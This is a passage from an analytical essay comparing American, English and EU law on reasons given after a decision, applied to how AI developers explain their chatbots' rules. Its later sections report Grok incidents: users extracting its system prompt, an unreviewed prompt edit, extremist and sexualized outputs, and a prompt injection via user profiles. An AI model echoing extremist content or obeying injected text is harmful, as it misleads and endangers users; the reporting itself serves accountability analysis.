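Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". The Court had refused late affidavits from agency officials before, and the public cannot respond in time to a late reason whether it comes from a secretary or her lawyer. He added that Kavanaugh had cited no authority for limiting the rule to individual cases. Wolfman (2021), in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, largely agrees that the Court was applying settled law.

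Kavanaugh has a point about authority, because the argument from delegated power is weak when the head of the agency adopts the late reason herself. But Nielsen was defending a decision Duke had made nine months earlier, and her office gave her no special knowledge of Duke's reasons. Kavanaugh could reply that Duke's reasons hardly matter for a policy still in effect, because people mainly need to know whether there is a good reason for it now. That is a fair argument about whether the policy should continue, but Nielsen could have continued it by making a new decision, without asking the Court to treat her reasons as if they dated from September 2017.

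### What counts as deciding again

If an agency can escape the Chenery rule by making a new decision, it has an incentive to call almost anything a new decision. The Supreme Court faced this problem two years later in a case about DHS's program of sending some migrants back to Mexico while immigration courts considered their cases.

DHS ended the program on 1 June 2021. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *State of Texas v. Biden* (2021), Texas and Missouri sued, and a trial judge told DHS either to run the program in good faith or to take a new action that complied with the law. On 29 October, while an appeal was pending, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas issued new memoranda. He withdrew the June memorandum, wrote that he was "hereby terminating" the program, and gave a much longer explanation.

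The appeals court saw this as a continuation of the June decision, not a new action, and thought that Mayorkas had never reopened that decision with an open mind. The two states complained that a "self-serving recital" should not be enough. Their worry is reasonable, since any official can write that a decision is new without having reconsidered the old one.

Eidelson answered in his brief to the Supreme Court that officials often act by using words, as a priest marries a couple by pronouncing them married. He also argued that an open mind cannot be the test for a second decision, because officials rarely have one when they make the first. He put weight on the fact that Mayorkas had stopped defending the June memorandum, so Mayorkas could at best hope that the courts would uphold the October one, and only from its own date.

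In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the October memoranda were a new action. Willamette Law Online's *Biden v. Texas* (2022) reports that the justices relied on the fact that Mayorkas had given "new reasons absent from" the June memorandum. Nielsen's memorandum had failed because its reasons were new, but Mayorkas could give new reasons because he had made a new decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Supreme Court Decides Biden v. Texas*, adds that the Court told the trial judge to assess the October memorandum, not the June one. The Court also held that ending the program did not violate the immigration statute, but the trial judge still had to decide whether the October reasons were good enough.

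### Testing three statements about the manifesto rule

Someone outside a court can apply this distinction by checking whether each sentence of the later text explains a ground already in the earlier one or adds a new one.

Suppose the team behind the manifesto rule wrote on 3 March, "The model keeps misquoting manifestos, so it should decline to compare them." On 22 April, the company might publish any of three statements.

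| Statement | Sentence | Compared with the note of 3 March | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "In February we tested 200 quotations and found 31 errors." | Gives the evidence of misquoting | Amplification |
| A | "Most of them gave one party's promise to another." | Describes the misquoting | Amplification |
| B | "The model misquotes manifestos." | Repeats the ground | Nothing new |
| B | "A party could sue us over a false quotation." | Moves from accuracy to legal risk | Added ground |
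| C | "A chatbot shouldn't influence how people vote." | Has nothing to do with misquoting | Added ground |
| C | "Voters can read the manifestos themselves." | Has nothing to do with misquoting | Added ground |

Statement A counts as amplification only because the company ran the tests in February. If it had run them in April, they might have shown that the team was right, but they could not have been part of the team's reasoning on 3 March.

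The second sentence of B is the hardest to classify. The risk of a lawsuit grows out of the misquoting, much as Nielsen's doubts grew out of Duke's belief that DACA was illegal, and a reader as generous as Bates might accept it as part of a fuller account of the old decision. One way to apply the Supreme Court's stricter approach is to ask whether the two grounds would lead the company to act differently. Legal risk is a separate ground on that test, because a team that cares about accuracy would try to fix the quotations, while a team that fears a lawsuit might be satisfied with a disclaimer even if the quotations stayed wrong.

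C is easier, because it would support the rule even if the model quoted every manifesto perfectly.

Because the test compares only texts, the sentence about legal risk fails even if the team feared a lawsuit in March. If the team wrote nothing on 3 March, the company has no stated ground to amplify, so all six sentences come too late.

### When a late reason does not count

A company may still be able to keep a rule after losing a late reason for it. If the company publishes statement C and a reviewer disregards it, the note about misquoting can still justify the rule for as long as the model misquotes manifestos. The company has a problem only if the original reason was bad or is no longer true. If a customer shows that by 22 April the model quotes manifestos correctly, the company can withdraw the rule, suspend it or adopt it again.

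The company should withdraw the rule if nobody with the authority to make it is willing to put their name to another reason. If those people need time to think, they can suspend the rule, provided little harm is likely in the meantime. The risk is small for the manifesto rule, and the company could have the model link to the original text whenever it quotes a party.

It would be reckless to suspend a rule against giving out dangerous drug doses merely because someone had explained it badly. The 90 days that Bates gave DHS are a better model. The company would leave the rule in force for a fixed period and drop it if nobody had produced an adequate reason by then.

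If the company has another reason, it can adopt the rule again. A clear notice might read: "From 22 April our model declines to compare manifestos because we don't want it to influence how people vote. We no longer rely on accuracy." Like Mayorkas, the company would give up its old reason and start from a new date. It should also put the rule through the same internal review as any other new rule, because an agency that decides again has to follow the procedure for a new decision.

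The notice would justify the rule only from 22 April. By then the model had been refusing users for 50 days, during which nobody at the company had decided that chatbots should stay out of elections. A user the model refused on 10 April could argue only against the accuracy reason. If a new reason could apply retroactively to her case, the company would lose nothing by giving a careless reason first and looking for a better one after a complaint.

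People affected by Duke's decision were in a similar position, with much more at stake. Walters notes that some young immigrants became old enough for DACA while Duke's memorandum was in force. California's attorney general maintained that a court order required DHS to accept their applications. Even if Wolf was entitled to stop taking new applications in July 2020, DHS may still have been wrong to refuse them in 2018.

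Agencies can sometimes apply new reasons to old events. In the second Chenery decision, the Court let the SEC use reasons it gave in 1945 against purchases that the managers had made years earlier, and Jackson objected to this. But the SEC was deciding what those particular managers should receive, whereas a developer that readopts a general rule for its model is deciding how the model will behave from then on.

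The company can't now answer the questions its model refused in March, so in most cases it owes users little more than an honest history. It should leave the original entry in its public list of changes and add the new one below it, with both dates and both reasons. If a business customer complains that the rule broke her voter guide in early April, the company should defend the rule for those weeks on accuracy alone, and admit that the model was already quoting the manifestos correctly, if it was.

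## Late reasons in English and European Union law

Courts in England and the European Union also distrust reasons that public bodies give after a decision. English judges sometimes accept a late reason, depending on the circumstances, while EU judges refuse them with a few exceptions. Like the Chenery rule, both sets of rules bind public bodies, not AI developers.

### England: clarifying a reason or replacing it

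A man who had moved from Greece asked Westminster City Council, a London local authority, for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, got no reply, and refused him on the ground that he had become homeless intentionally. According to vLex's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, the stated reason concerned whether his family had suffered harassment in their old home and could reasonably have stayed there. The council later admitted that this reason was inaccurate. Five or six months after refusing him, by which time he had gone to court, it claimed that its real reason was that he had accommodation available in Greece.

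The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on the new reason. Its decision in *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (decided in November 1995, reported in 1996) is still the starting point in English law. Lord Justice Hutchison held that a court may use later evidence to clarify the stated reasons and, exceptionally, to correct or add to them. His examples were a copying error, a missing word and an unclear phrase. Such evidence should generally provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

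Nobody had challenged the council's honesty about its new reason, so the council may well have been disclosing its original reason late. Hutchison thought that made no difference. People need reasons to know why they lost and whether to challenge the decision, and an authority that can swap its reasons later has less incentive to be careful at the start. He also worried that in other cases the supposed true reasons might be second thoughts. Judges would then have to hear witnesses and order the disclosure of documents, which they rarely do when they review public decisions. The court quashed the refusal and told the council to reconsider the application.

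Hutchison limited his remarks to the housing statute, which required the council to give its reasons at the same time as its decision. He also encouraged authorities to explain their decisions further, or agree to reconsider them, in letters before anyone sues.

The High Court considered the cases that this left open in *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001). Aletta Nash, an art student, complained that her second-year marks took too little account of events such as the deaths of her mother and grandmother. A college committee heard her appeal and rejected it in a letter of 30 June 2000, which discussed only inconsistencies in the examiners' records. Her lawyers objected that the committee had given no reasons on her main arguments, and she sued at the end of September. A few days later the head of the college, who had not sat on the committee, sent her the missing reasons. The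 committee's chairman later confirmed them in a witness statement.

Mr Justice Stanley Burnton drew a list of considerations from the earlier cases and added the last two himself.

| What the judge considers | Nash's case |
|---|---|
| Does a statute require reasons as part of the notice of the decision? If so, late reasons count only exceptionally, if at all | No rule expressly required this |
| Do the new reasons fit the original ones? | The first letter had not dealt with her main arguments, so he saw no real contradiction |
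| Did the whole committee hold these reasons at the time? | Only the chairman vouched for them, but the judge believed him |
| Is there a real risk that someone composed them later to support the decision? | The college had seen her draft claim, but nobody challenged its good faith |
| How long was the delay? | About three months, which did not cast doubt on the chairman's memory |
| Did the reasons come in correspondence or after a lawsuit began? | They came just after she sued, but grew out of letters meant to avoid a lawsuit |
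| How serious is the subject? | The marks could have only a marginal effect on her degree |
| How experienced are the people who decided? Judges expect less of occasional, non-lawyer members | The chairman was the college's dean of design |

He accepted the late reasons "not without considerable hesitation" and put the case at the extreme end of what a court should allow.

The result is a little uncomfortable to compare with *Ermakov*, where Westminster lost because it had given a reason and then contradicted it. The college won partly because its first letter left out so much that there was little to contradict. No statute required the college to give reasons with its decision, which explains much of the difference, but a body that knows both cases might conclude that a vague letter is safer than a specific one.

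The test also relies heavily on memory. In a 1998 case that Burnton quoted, Mr Justice Laws warned that a late explanation, even one given in perfect good faith, may differ from the decision-maker's actual reasons. He still accepted the late explanation in that case because he was satisfied that the committee had held those reasons when it decided.

Later judges have kept the graded approach but have been wary of statements written for a lawsuit. In 2001 the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal for children with special educational needs should not expand on its reasons once someone has appealed, unless the circumstances are exceptional. The following year a High Court judge added to the list the general question of whether it would be just to admit the new evidence.

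The judge in *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014) was much stricter. A planning inspector had given a witness statement about his own decision, and the judge objected that such statements should not become "a backdoor second decision letter". The law provided for one letter with reasons, so the judge would have excluded the statement even if it only clarified those reasons. If he was wrong, he thought a court should first work out what the letter meant without the statement, and only then ask whether the statement clarified or contradicted it. Anyone comparing a company's old note with its new explanation could sensibly interpret the note first in the same way, because the explanation can easily influence how they read an ambiguous note.

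### The European Union: reasons together with the decision

The EU treaties require its institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. The leading early case on the timing of reasons came from a recruitment competition that the European Parliament announced in 1979. Each of the 2,140 applicants needed 24 marks out of 40 for qualifications to take the tests. Bernard Michel received a standard letter telling him he had fallen short. He asked for the criteria and his marks. Three months later, the selection board's chairman replied with another standard letter, saying that Michel had been rejected for insufficient professional experience and refusing further details because the board's deliberations were secret.

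The Parliament disclosed the marks only during the lawsuit. Michel had received the maximum of 22 for his degree and none of the other 18 available, although he had done postgraduate study and worked for about a decade. In *Opinion of Advocate General Sir Gordon Slynn*, Slynn (1981) advised the Court to reject the case because Michel's internal complaint had arrived a day late. He still thought both letters inadequate, because a candidate who is told only which condition he failed can't tell whether the refusal was justified. The late disclosure helped Michel more than the Parliament, because Slynn noticed that Michel had lost marks for his further studies as well as his experience, which made the second letter inaccurate.

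In European Union law, an institution must in principle give a person its reasons together with the decision that harms her, and it cannot make up for failing to do so by letting her learn them in court. The usual authority for this principle is the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Michel v Parliament* (1981).

The Court applied this principle again on 29 January 2026, in a case described in *Staff Matters* (2026), a newsletter from Union Syndicale, a trade union for EU staff. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had refused to move an employee to a higher grade and had not told him how his merits compared with those of the colleagues it did move. A lower EU court let the agency explain this during the lawsuit, on the ground that he could have guessed the reason from an advisory committee's opinion. The Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the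 refusal.

The Court distinguished a decision with no reasons from a decision with inadequate ones. An institution can never supply missing reasons in court, and a contradictory or unintelligible statement counts as missing. It can add to inadequate reasons only in exceptional cases, and only if the person affected already had a clear account of at least the main reasons. The Court's example was a competition with so many candidates that the institution could not practically give each of them full reasons in time. Even then, judges must check that the person can effectively respond to the added reasons at that stage of the case. An institution may still improve its reasons before the case reaches court, when it answers an employee's internal complaint.

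*Staff Matters* welcomes the ruling and expects it to matter wherever EU institutions have wide discretion, because when judges defer to an institution's assessment, its stated reasons are most of what is left to review. This is the view of a lawyer who represents staff, but his conclusion follows from the reason he gives.

EU courts accept short reasons more readily than late ones. In 2011 the Council of the EU froze the funds of Nadiany Bamba, a newspaper publisher in Côte d'Ivoire, where a disputed presidential election had led to a violent crisis. In its entry on her, the Council identified her publishing group and newspaper and accused her of obstructing peace through incitement and disinformation about the election. A lower court ruled that these reasons were not detailed enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General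 Court* (2012) explains that the higher court reversed that ruling because the entry was specific about her conduct and she necessarily knew the political background. The higher court added that whether the reasons were adequate was a separate question from whether the accusations were true.

*Bamba* allows an institution to leave out of its reasons what the person already knows, which makes the Court's approach more workable than it first appears. It does not allow the institution to add a reason later.

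The EU's Digital Services Act already requires private companies that host users' content to send a specific explanation when they restrict a user's content or account. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examined 25 published explanations from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the first round of coding, but many of these explanations seem to have the fault Slynn found in Michel's letters. The duty covers restrictions on content and accounts, so it does not obviously apply to a chatbot that declines to answer a question.

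### The three rules compared

| | United States | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the body add? | A fuller account of the stated ground, but no new ground | Clarification; exceptionally a correction or addition, but no fundamental change | Detail on the main reasons it already gave; nothing if it gave none |
| Who may add it? | The agency, but not its lawyers on their own | The people who decided, preferably all of them | The institution that decided |
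| Until when? | Even during a lawsuit, if it only amplifies | No fixed limit, but judges are much warier once a lawsuit begins | Normally until it answers an internal complaint, if there is one; in court only exceptionally |
| What if the reasons fail? | The court usually sends the decision back | The court usually quashes it, and the body may have to decide again | The court annuls it |

The manifesto rule shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the developer were a public body, and on 3 March it sent the team's note about misquoted manifestos to a customer whose voter guide depended on comparing manifestos. The customer sues on 20 April. Two days later, the developer offers the court further explanations.

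The developer first mentions the figures from its February tests. An American court could accept them as amplification. An English judge probably would too, since the figures fit the note and a dated test report would show that nobody made them up for the lawsuit. An EU court would probably refuse to consider them, because the developer could have included them in March. But the note might be enough without them, especially if the customer had reported some of the misquotations herself and so already knew what the note meant.

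Next, the developer mentions the risk that a party might sue over a false quotation. American law excludes this as an added ground. An EU court would exclude it too, since the customer would have to prepare a new argument about legal risk. English law is less certain. The new reason doesn't contradict the note, and emails from early March might prove that the team had it in mind. But the developer raised it only after the customer sued, so a cautious judge would probably exclude it. All three systems would reject the unrelated claim that chatbots shouldn't influence how people vote.

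The order changes if the developer sent the customer no reason in March. An American court would have no ground to review and would send the matter back. An EU court would annul the decision without considering the later explanation. In England, if no statute required reasons with the decision, the developer could argue that its case resembled Nash's and that it was adding a missing reason rather than replacing one it had already given. It might well lose, but it would have a better chance than if it had written down a false reason.

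### Which approach suits a developer that changes its model every week?

The best argument for a graded test is that people who work quickly write poor notes. An employee who changes a system prompt on a Friday afternoon might write only "manifestos: decline, bad quotes", and a strict reviewer might find this unintelligible even though the whole team understood it. If the company could lose a good rule over one careless word, it might have lawyers draft every entry, which would take longer and probably make the entries less informative. A reviewer using Burnton's list could make allowances for a minor rule, a short delay and an author who isn't a lawyer. She could also treat a helpful answer to a customer's first letter more generously than a statement prepared for a dispute.

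However, a graded test works only if someone can tell whether the late reason is genuine. Burnton had a signed witness statement and two sets of lawyers, and he was judging the chairman's memory of a long hearing. A developer that changes its model weekly would have made about seven more changes between 3 March and 22 April, and few people could reliably recall why they made each one. A customer reading the company's blog post can't question the people who made the changes. The graded test also favors a company that writes very little, because a vague note fits almost any later explanation.

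This problem is worse when an algorithm contributed to the decision. According to Brandes's summary of her work on English law, the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe distinguishes an explanation of how someone reached a decision from their reasons for making it, and warns that public bodies may offer retrospective justifications. Suppose an automated monitoring tool gave manifesto comparisons a high risk score in March, and an employee switched them off because of the score. The log would show how the decision came about. In April she could read the score as a warning about accuracy, political bias or lawsuits. Each reading would be consistent with the log, so the English question about consistency would not rule any of them out. Cobbe suggests that the law may need a way for the person in charge to show that they did not simply adopt the system's output. The employee could largely show this with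 one sentence, written in March, explaining why she thought the score justified the change.

Developers can readopt a rule quickly, so a strict bar on new grounds seems the better choice for them. But the bar should be closer to the American version than to the EU one, because refusing February's test results achieves little when they only support the reason the team gave.

The developer could also apply some of English law's tolerance for honest mistakes to its own notes. If whoever wrote "bad quotes" notices on 5 March that nobody will understand the note, she should be free to add a clearer entry beneath it, with its own date. A correction made on 5 March deserves more trust than one made on 22 April, because no customer has complained yet and she doesn't know which version would help the company win.

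## Whose explanation counts as the organization's

The employee who wrote "bad quotes" can correct her own note because she made the decision. By 22 April, when users are complaining, the explanation is more likely to come from a lawyer, a press officer or the chief executive. Roberts wrote in the DACA case that the problem was the timing and not the speaker, but the late reason in that case came from the head of the department, who clearly could speak for it. Often the speaker's authority is in doubt too, and an outsider may learn very little from a prompt reason given by someone who had no say in the decision.

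### Why courts discount reasons from lawyers

The case usually cited on reasons supplied by lawyers arose from a trucking dispute in Nebraska. In 1956 the Teamsters union was trying to organize workers at small local carriers, which relied on larger companies to carry their freight in and out of the state. The larger companies' contracts let union members refuse goods from any firm in a dispute with the union, and many of those companies stopped exchanging freight with the small carriers. Twelve small carriers set up a new company and asked the Interstate Commerce Commission to let it run long-distance routes. The Commission granted part of the request. It could instead have ordered the larger companies to resume service, but it wrote only that the existence of other remedies "does not alter the situation".

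The Commission's lawyers later argued that an order to resume service would not have worked. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Truck Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1962), Justice Byron White answered that the Commission had made no such finding, and that courts "may not accept appellate counsel's post hoc rationalizations for agency action". He added that the evidence did not support the argument. For example, the lawyers claimed that an order might worsen the larger companies' labor troubles until they stopped running altogether, but the Commission itself had described the companies' fear of union reprisals as greatly exaggerated.

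The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to car safety in its 1983 *State Farm* decision. Federal regulators had required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the requirement in 1981 because manufacturers planned to use belts that people could detach. That reason did not apply to airbags, but the regulators wrote nothing about requiring airbags alone. In court, defenders of the repeal raised problems with airbags, including how to fit them in small cars and how the public would react. The Court rejected these arguments because the regulators had not given them as reasons when they dropped the requirement.

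The arguments about small cars may have been sound. But a lawyer's job is to find arguments that win, and finding one doesn't show that anyone with power over the decision would have acted on it.

### Who can speak for an agency

Courts have looked more closely at who speaks for an agency in cases about what its rules mean. They sometimes accept an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous rule, so they need to know whether a reading is really the agency's. These cases concern a rule's meaning rather than the reasons for adopting it, but they raise much the same question about who speaks for the agency.

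In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), two government bodies disagreed about a rule on breathing masks. The Secretary of Labor, who writes and enforces workplace safety rules, had fined a steel company $10,000 because 28 workers' masks fitted too loosely to protect them from cancer-causing fumes. A separate commission, which hears employers' challenges, thought he had cited the wrong rule. The Court held that the Secretary's reading should prevail if it was reasonable, because whoever wrote a rule is better placed to reconstruct its purpose, and whoever enforces it sees more of the problems that arise under it.

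The company objected that the Secretary had merely taken a position to win a case. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that issuing a citation and defending it before the commission were part of the job Congress had given the Secretary. An interpretation that lawyers first offer to a reviewing court isn't an exercise of the agency's power, because the agency has already finished its work. The same interpretation could therefore count as the agency's position if it appeared in the citation, but as a lawyer's rationalization if it was first offered on appeal.

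Justice Elena Kagan set out more detailed limits in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a veteran, sought back payment of benefits, and his claim depended on the meaning of "relevant" in a government rule. Kagan wrote that a reading must be the agency's "authoritative" or "official position", issued by the people and through the channels the agency uses to make policy on the subject. The head of the agency need not have approved it, since courts had accepted staff memoranda published in the government's official journal. They had refused to rely on a mid-level official's speech and on an informal memorandum about a telephone call. The reading must also reflect the agency's expertise and its "fair and considered judgment", rather than merely being convenient in a lawsuit.

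Even a formal decision may not meet this standard. A single member of the Board of Veterans' Appeals had ruled against Kisor. The government's own lawyer told the Court that about 100 members individually decided some 80,000 cases a year, without setting precedents. He questioned whether one member's ruling was the considered judgment of the whole agency. There is the same doubt about whether a reply from a company's customer support desk is the considered judgment of the company.

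In a part of her opinion that only three other justices joined, Kagan advised anyone who wants to know what a rule means to "Ask its author." She conceded that this works less well if the author never thought about the question or a lot of time has passed.

Courts may stop deferring to agencies in this way. The Supreme Court has already overruled a similar doctrine for agencies' readings of statutes (May and Myers, *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States*, asks the Court to overrule *Kisor* as well. But *Kisor*'s tests for whether a statement is the agency's own would still be useful to someone who gives that statement no special weight.

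### Press officers compared with lawyers

When a chatbot misbehaves, the first explanation often comes from the company's communications team. The team is in some ways like an agency's lawyer, but outsiders have fewer protections than they would with an agency.

| | Agency's lawyer in court | Company's press officer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the decision | None; the agency decides | Usually none, though an executive may have approved the statement |
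| Knowledge of the decision | Works from an administrative record that the other side can also read | Relies on what colleagues tell her, often within hours |
| Audience | A judge, with an opponent ready to answer | Reporters and users, who can ask questions but can't insist on answers |
| If the statement is wrong | The court can reject it, and can discipline a lawyer who misleads it | The company may have to correct it in public; a penalty depends on someone bringing a case |

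A press officer's unsupported account of a company's reasons therefore deserves at least as much caution as a lawyer's. If she knows more than a lawyer would, for example because she attended the meeting where the team adopted the rule, she should say so. A lawyer who attended might not be free to say so, because privilege can cover what the company told the lawyer.

Requiring an engineer's signature on explanations need not slow down urgent news, even at a company that speaks through press officers about everything. Users mainly need to know quickly what has gone wrong and whether the company has stopped it. A press officer can tell them that the same day and leave the reasons to the people who know them.

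### Three explanations of Grok

In 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had to explain the behavior of its chatbot, Grok, three times. Grok answers questions on its own website and replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X.

In February, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who led its engineering, responded on X within about a day. He said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the company had reversed it once users pointed it out. He also said Musk had not been involved.

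Babuschkin had authority over engineering and could ask the employee what had happened. Outsiders could check the wording because the company had not hidden the prompt, but they could not check who had written the instruction or whether anyone had approved it. Critics alleged that it was meant to protect Musk and Trump. It would have had that effect, but no one can tell from the wording whether the employee acted alone.

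On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. Less than two days later, xAI's official account stated that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt Grok used on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It said the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. The company did not publish the added words, name the person, give that person's reason or explain how one person could get past the review. Some critics suspected Musk, who has made similar claims about South Africa. That remains an allegation, and the statement gave readers no way to confirm it or rule it out.

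The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code and its history. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the company also introduced 24-hour monitoring and additional review.

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes two explanations. On 9 July, the day after xAI paused Grok's replies, Musk told a user that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on Friday 11 July, an unnamed "team" apologized through Grok's own X account and said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The team said it had experimented with the instructions to find the harmful lines, including one that described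 Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and others instructing it to match a post's tone and keep the reply engaging.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since an instruction to match users' tone would make a chatbot more compliant. But Musk emphasized what users had asked for, while the team blamed the company's own instructions. Musk had the most authority at xAI, but the team had done the investigation, and its statement looks more like the kind of considered judgment Kagan described. The team said the instructions made Grok echo extremist posts, but that doesn't explain why Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting, as Engadget reports.

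In the apology, the team also identified the lines that had misled the model as the cause, but gave no reason for those lines. They didn't say who had written them, what those people wanted, or why the company had later retired them. Someone at xAI presumably decided that Grok should not be afraid to offend people, which is a value rule.

By July, outsiders had some evidence of their own because xAI had published the prompts. The public history showed that xAI had told Grok around 6 July not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and had removed the line on 8 July. Readers could therefore ask whether this deliberate edit had contributed, which they couldn't learn from the team's list of old instructions. But a published file contains only what the company puts in it, and by the team's own account, other code had added instructions to what Grok received.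 The file's history shows when the words changed, but not necessarily why.

### When the company says nobody decided

A company that says "The aim was accuracy" admits that it made a decision and gives a reason for it, while one that says "No one authorized this" denies that the decision was its own. OpenAI's account of an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025 fits neither case, because OpenAI had approved the release and was explaining an effect it had not intended.

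Notes about the merits of a rule can't show whether anyone authorized it. Suppose the developer says on 22 April that nobody authorized the manifesto rule. To check this, an outside reviewer would need the access log, which shows whose account changed the prompt and when. She would also need the list of people allowed to make such changes and the review record, which should show who approved this one or how someone avoided the review. She should also ask for messages from around 3 March, because a manager may have requested the change in a chat, outside the approval system.

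"Unauthorized" could describe different events. An intruder might have used a stolen password, or an employee might have edited a file without permission. An employee who was allowed to edit the file might have skipped a required review, either on her own initiative or because a senior executive told her to. If an executive told her to, the change broke the company's procedure, but it would be misleading to say that nobody in charge had decided on it. xAI's statement in May that someone had bypassed its review process is consistent with each of these possibilities.

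Babuschkin's account in February raises a different problem. If xAI let employees change the prompt without anyone's approval, the employee was using a power the company had given her, even if her managers disliked the result. Under *Kisor*, a staff document can be an agency's position even if the agency's head never approved it. By similar reasoning, the instruction was xAI's value rule while it was in force, and the reason for it was the employee's belief that it would help. The company could still reject that reason and reverse the rule, as it did.

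A company can also adopt an unauthorized change by leaving it in place. If the developer's managers discover the manifesto rule on 10 March and do nothing until users complain on 20 April, they can truthfully say they didn't authorize the edit, but they still have to explain why they kept it for 41 days. So the reviewer needs to know when someone with the power to reverse the change learned of it.

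None of this requires the company to publish an employee's name. An independent auditor could inspect the log and check whether the person had permission, whether anyone had approved the change and how long it lasted. Without some such check, the company can conveniently answer criticism of almost any embarrassing rule by saying "no one authorized this," and avoid defending either the rule or the reason for it.

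### Meta's disowned guidelines

Meta tried to disown a rule that had apparently been through its approval process. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Some examples allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child. According to Reuters, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

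Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them. It did so after Reuters asked about them.

Stone could speak with authority about the removal, a new decision that the company had already carried out. His claim that the examples had been inconsistent with Meta's policies needed more support, because the approved document was itself a statement of policy. People who approve 200 pages may not read every example, so perhaps no senior person consciously chose these. But if that were enough to disown them, a company could disown any line in a long document once it became embarrassing. It seems fairer to treat the examples as Meta's rules until Meta removed them, and to ask for the drafting history and the approvers' comments if the company wants to show they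 were a mistake.

### When the chatbot apologizes

At the end of December 2025, users were getting Grok to produce sexualized images of real people, including children. Grok's account posted an apology for an image of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16, describing a failure of safeguards and claiming that xAI was reviewing the matter. Soon afterwards, the same account replied that the images were "just pixels" and that people who were upset should log off. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, in *Grok’un sözde “özrü”*, pointed out that the wording of a request shapes such replies, and criticized news organizations for treating Grok as a spokesman. xAI itself answered press questions with an automated message accusing the traditional media of lying.

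Neither reply was the company's explanation, because a language model can write a plausible apology without access to any record of what the staff decided, and nobody at xAI had to approve either text. The claim about a review was not evidence that one was taking place. Readers had some reason to mistake the replies for company statements, since xAI's staff had posted their own apology from the same account the previous July.

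Statements from people at the company didn't explain why Grok had made the images either. *grok*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Bode, reports that Musk eventually warned that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences". Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* reports that xAI at first limited image generation through Grok's replies on X to paying users. New Mexico has since sued Musk and the company, and Vikram's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) says the state alleges that warnings from staff were ignored. If that allegation is true, the explanation "a failure of safeguards" left out a decision that people made.

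It happened again in August 2026, when users wrote false and violent statements about Musk in their profiles and Grok repeated them on request. According to IBTimes UK, Grok's output attributed this to a "prompt-injection glitch", meaning that Grok had treated text it was only supposed to process as an instruction. That diagnosis is plausible, but it came from the system that had failed, and IBTimes UK reports that neither xAI nor Musk made a formal statement.

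A chatbot's output can still be useful evidence. In February 2025, Grok's output revealed the instruction about Musk and Trump, and xAI then confirmed it. But repeating an instruction is different from explaining why somebody wrote it. A model's explanation should count as a lead to investigate until a person with authority adopts it.

### Deciding whether an explanation is the company's

The agency cases and the xAI and Meta statements suggest four questions to ask about any explanation.

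| Question | Better sign | Worse sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who had authority? | The person responsible for the rule signs the statement or approves it by name | An unnamed team or spokesperson signs it |
| How does the speaker know? | She took part in the decision, or cites a dated record of it | She repeats what a colleague told her |
| Where did it appear? | In the model specification, the public list of changes or a formal report | In a reply to one user, or in the chatbot's output |
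| Does the company stand by it? | It applies the same reason to similar cases and corrects mistakes openly | Executives give different reasons and nobody reconciles them |

Authority and knowledge matter most, but one person needn't have both. For the manifesto rule, the head of the team might issue a good statement that quotes the note of 3 March, even if a press officer wrote it. A post from the chief executive would be weaker if he first heard of the rule on 20 April. He could adopt the rule again for his own reasons, but he would be guessing about the original ones.

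The test should be stricter when the company wants to benefit from an explanation than when a user wants to hold the company to it. Suppose a press officer tells a customer that the rule exists only to ensure accuracy, and the customer spends weeks collecting evidence that the model now quotes correctly. The company shouldn't be able to answer that the press officer had no authority to give reasons, because it chose her to speak and could have noticed her mistake much more easily than the customer could. But if the company wants to use her statement to defend the rule, it should have to show that the people who made the rule actually had that reason.

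## Pretext: a stated reason that was not the real one

People who give a false reason for a decision rarely admit it, so anyone who suspects them has to look at dates, emails and how they behaved. The leading American case on pretext concerned a question on a census form.

### How the citizenship question came back

The Constitution requires a count of the population every ten years, and Congress lets the Secretary of Commerce choose most of the questions on the form. Until 1950 the form usually included a question for every household about citizenship or place of birth. By 2010 it no longer did, and the Census Bureau, which runs the count, had long resisted bringing the question back because it expected some noncitizens not to respond. If the count missed them, states where many of them live could lose federal money or seats in Congress.

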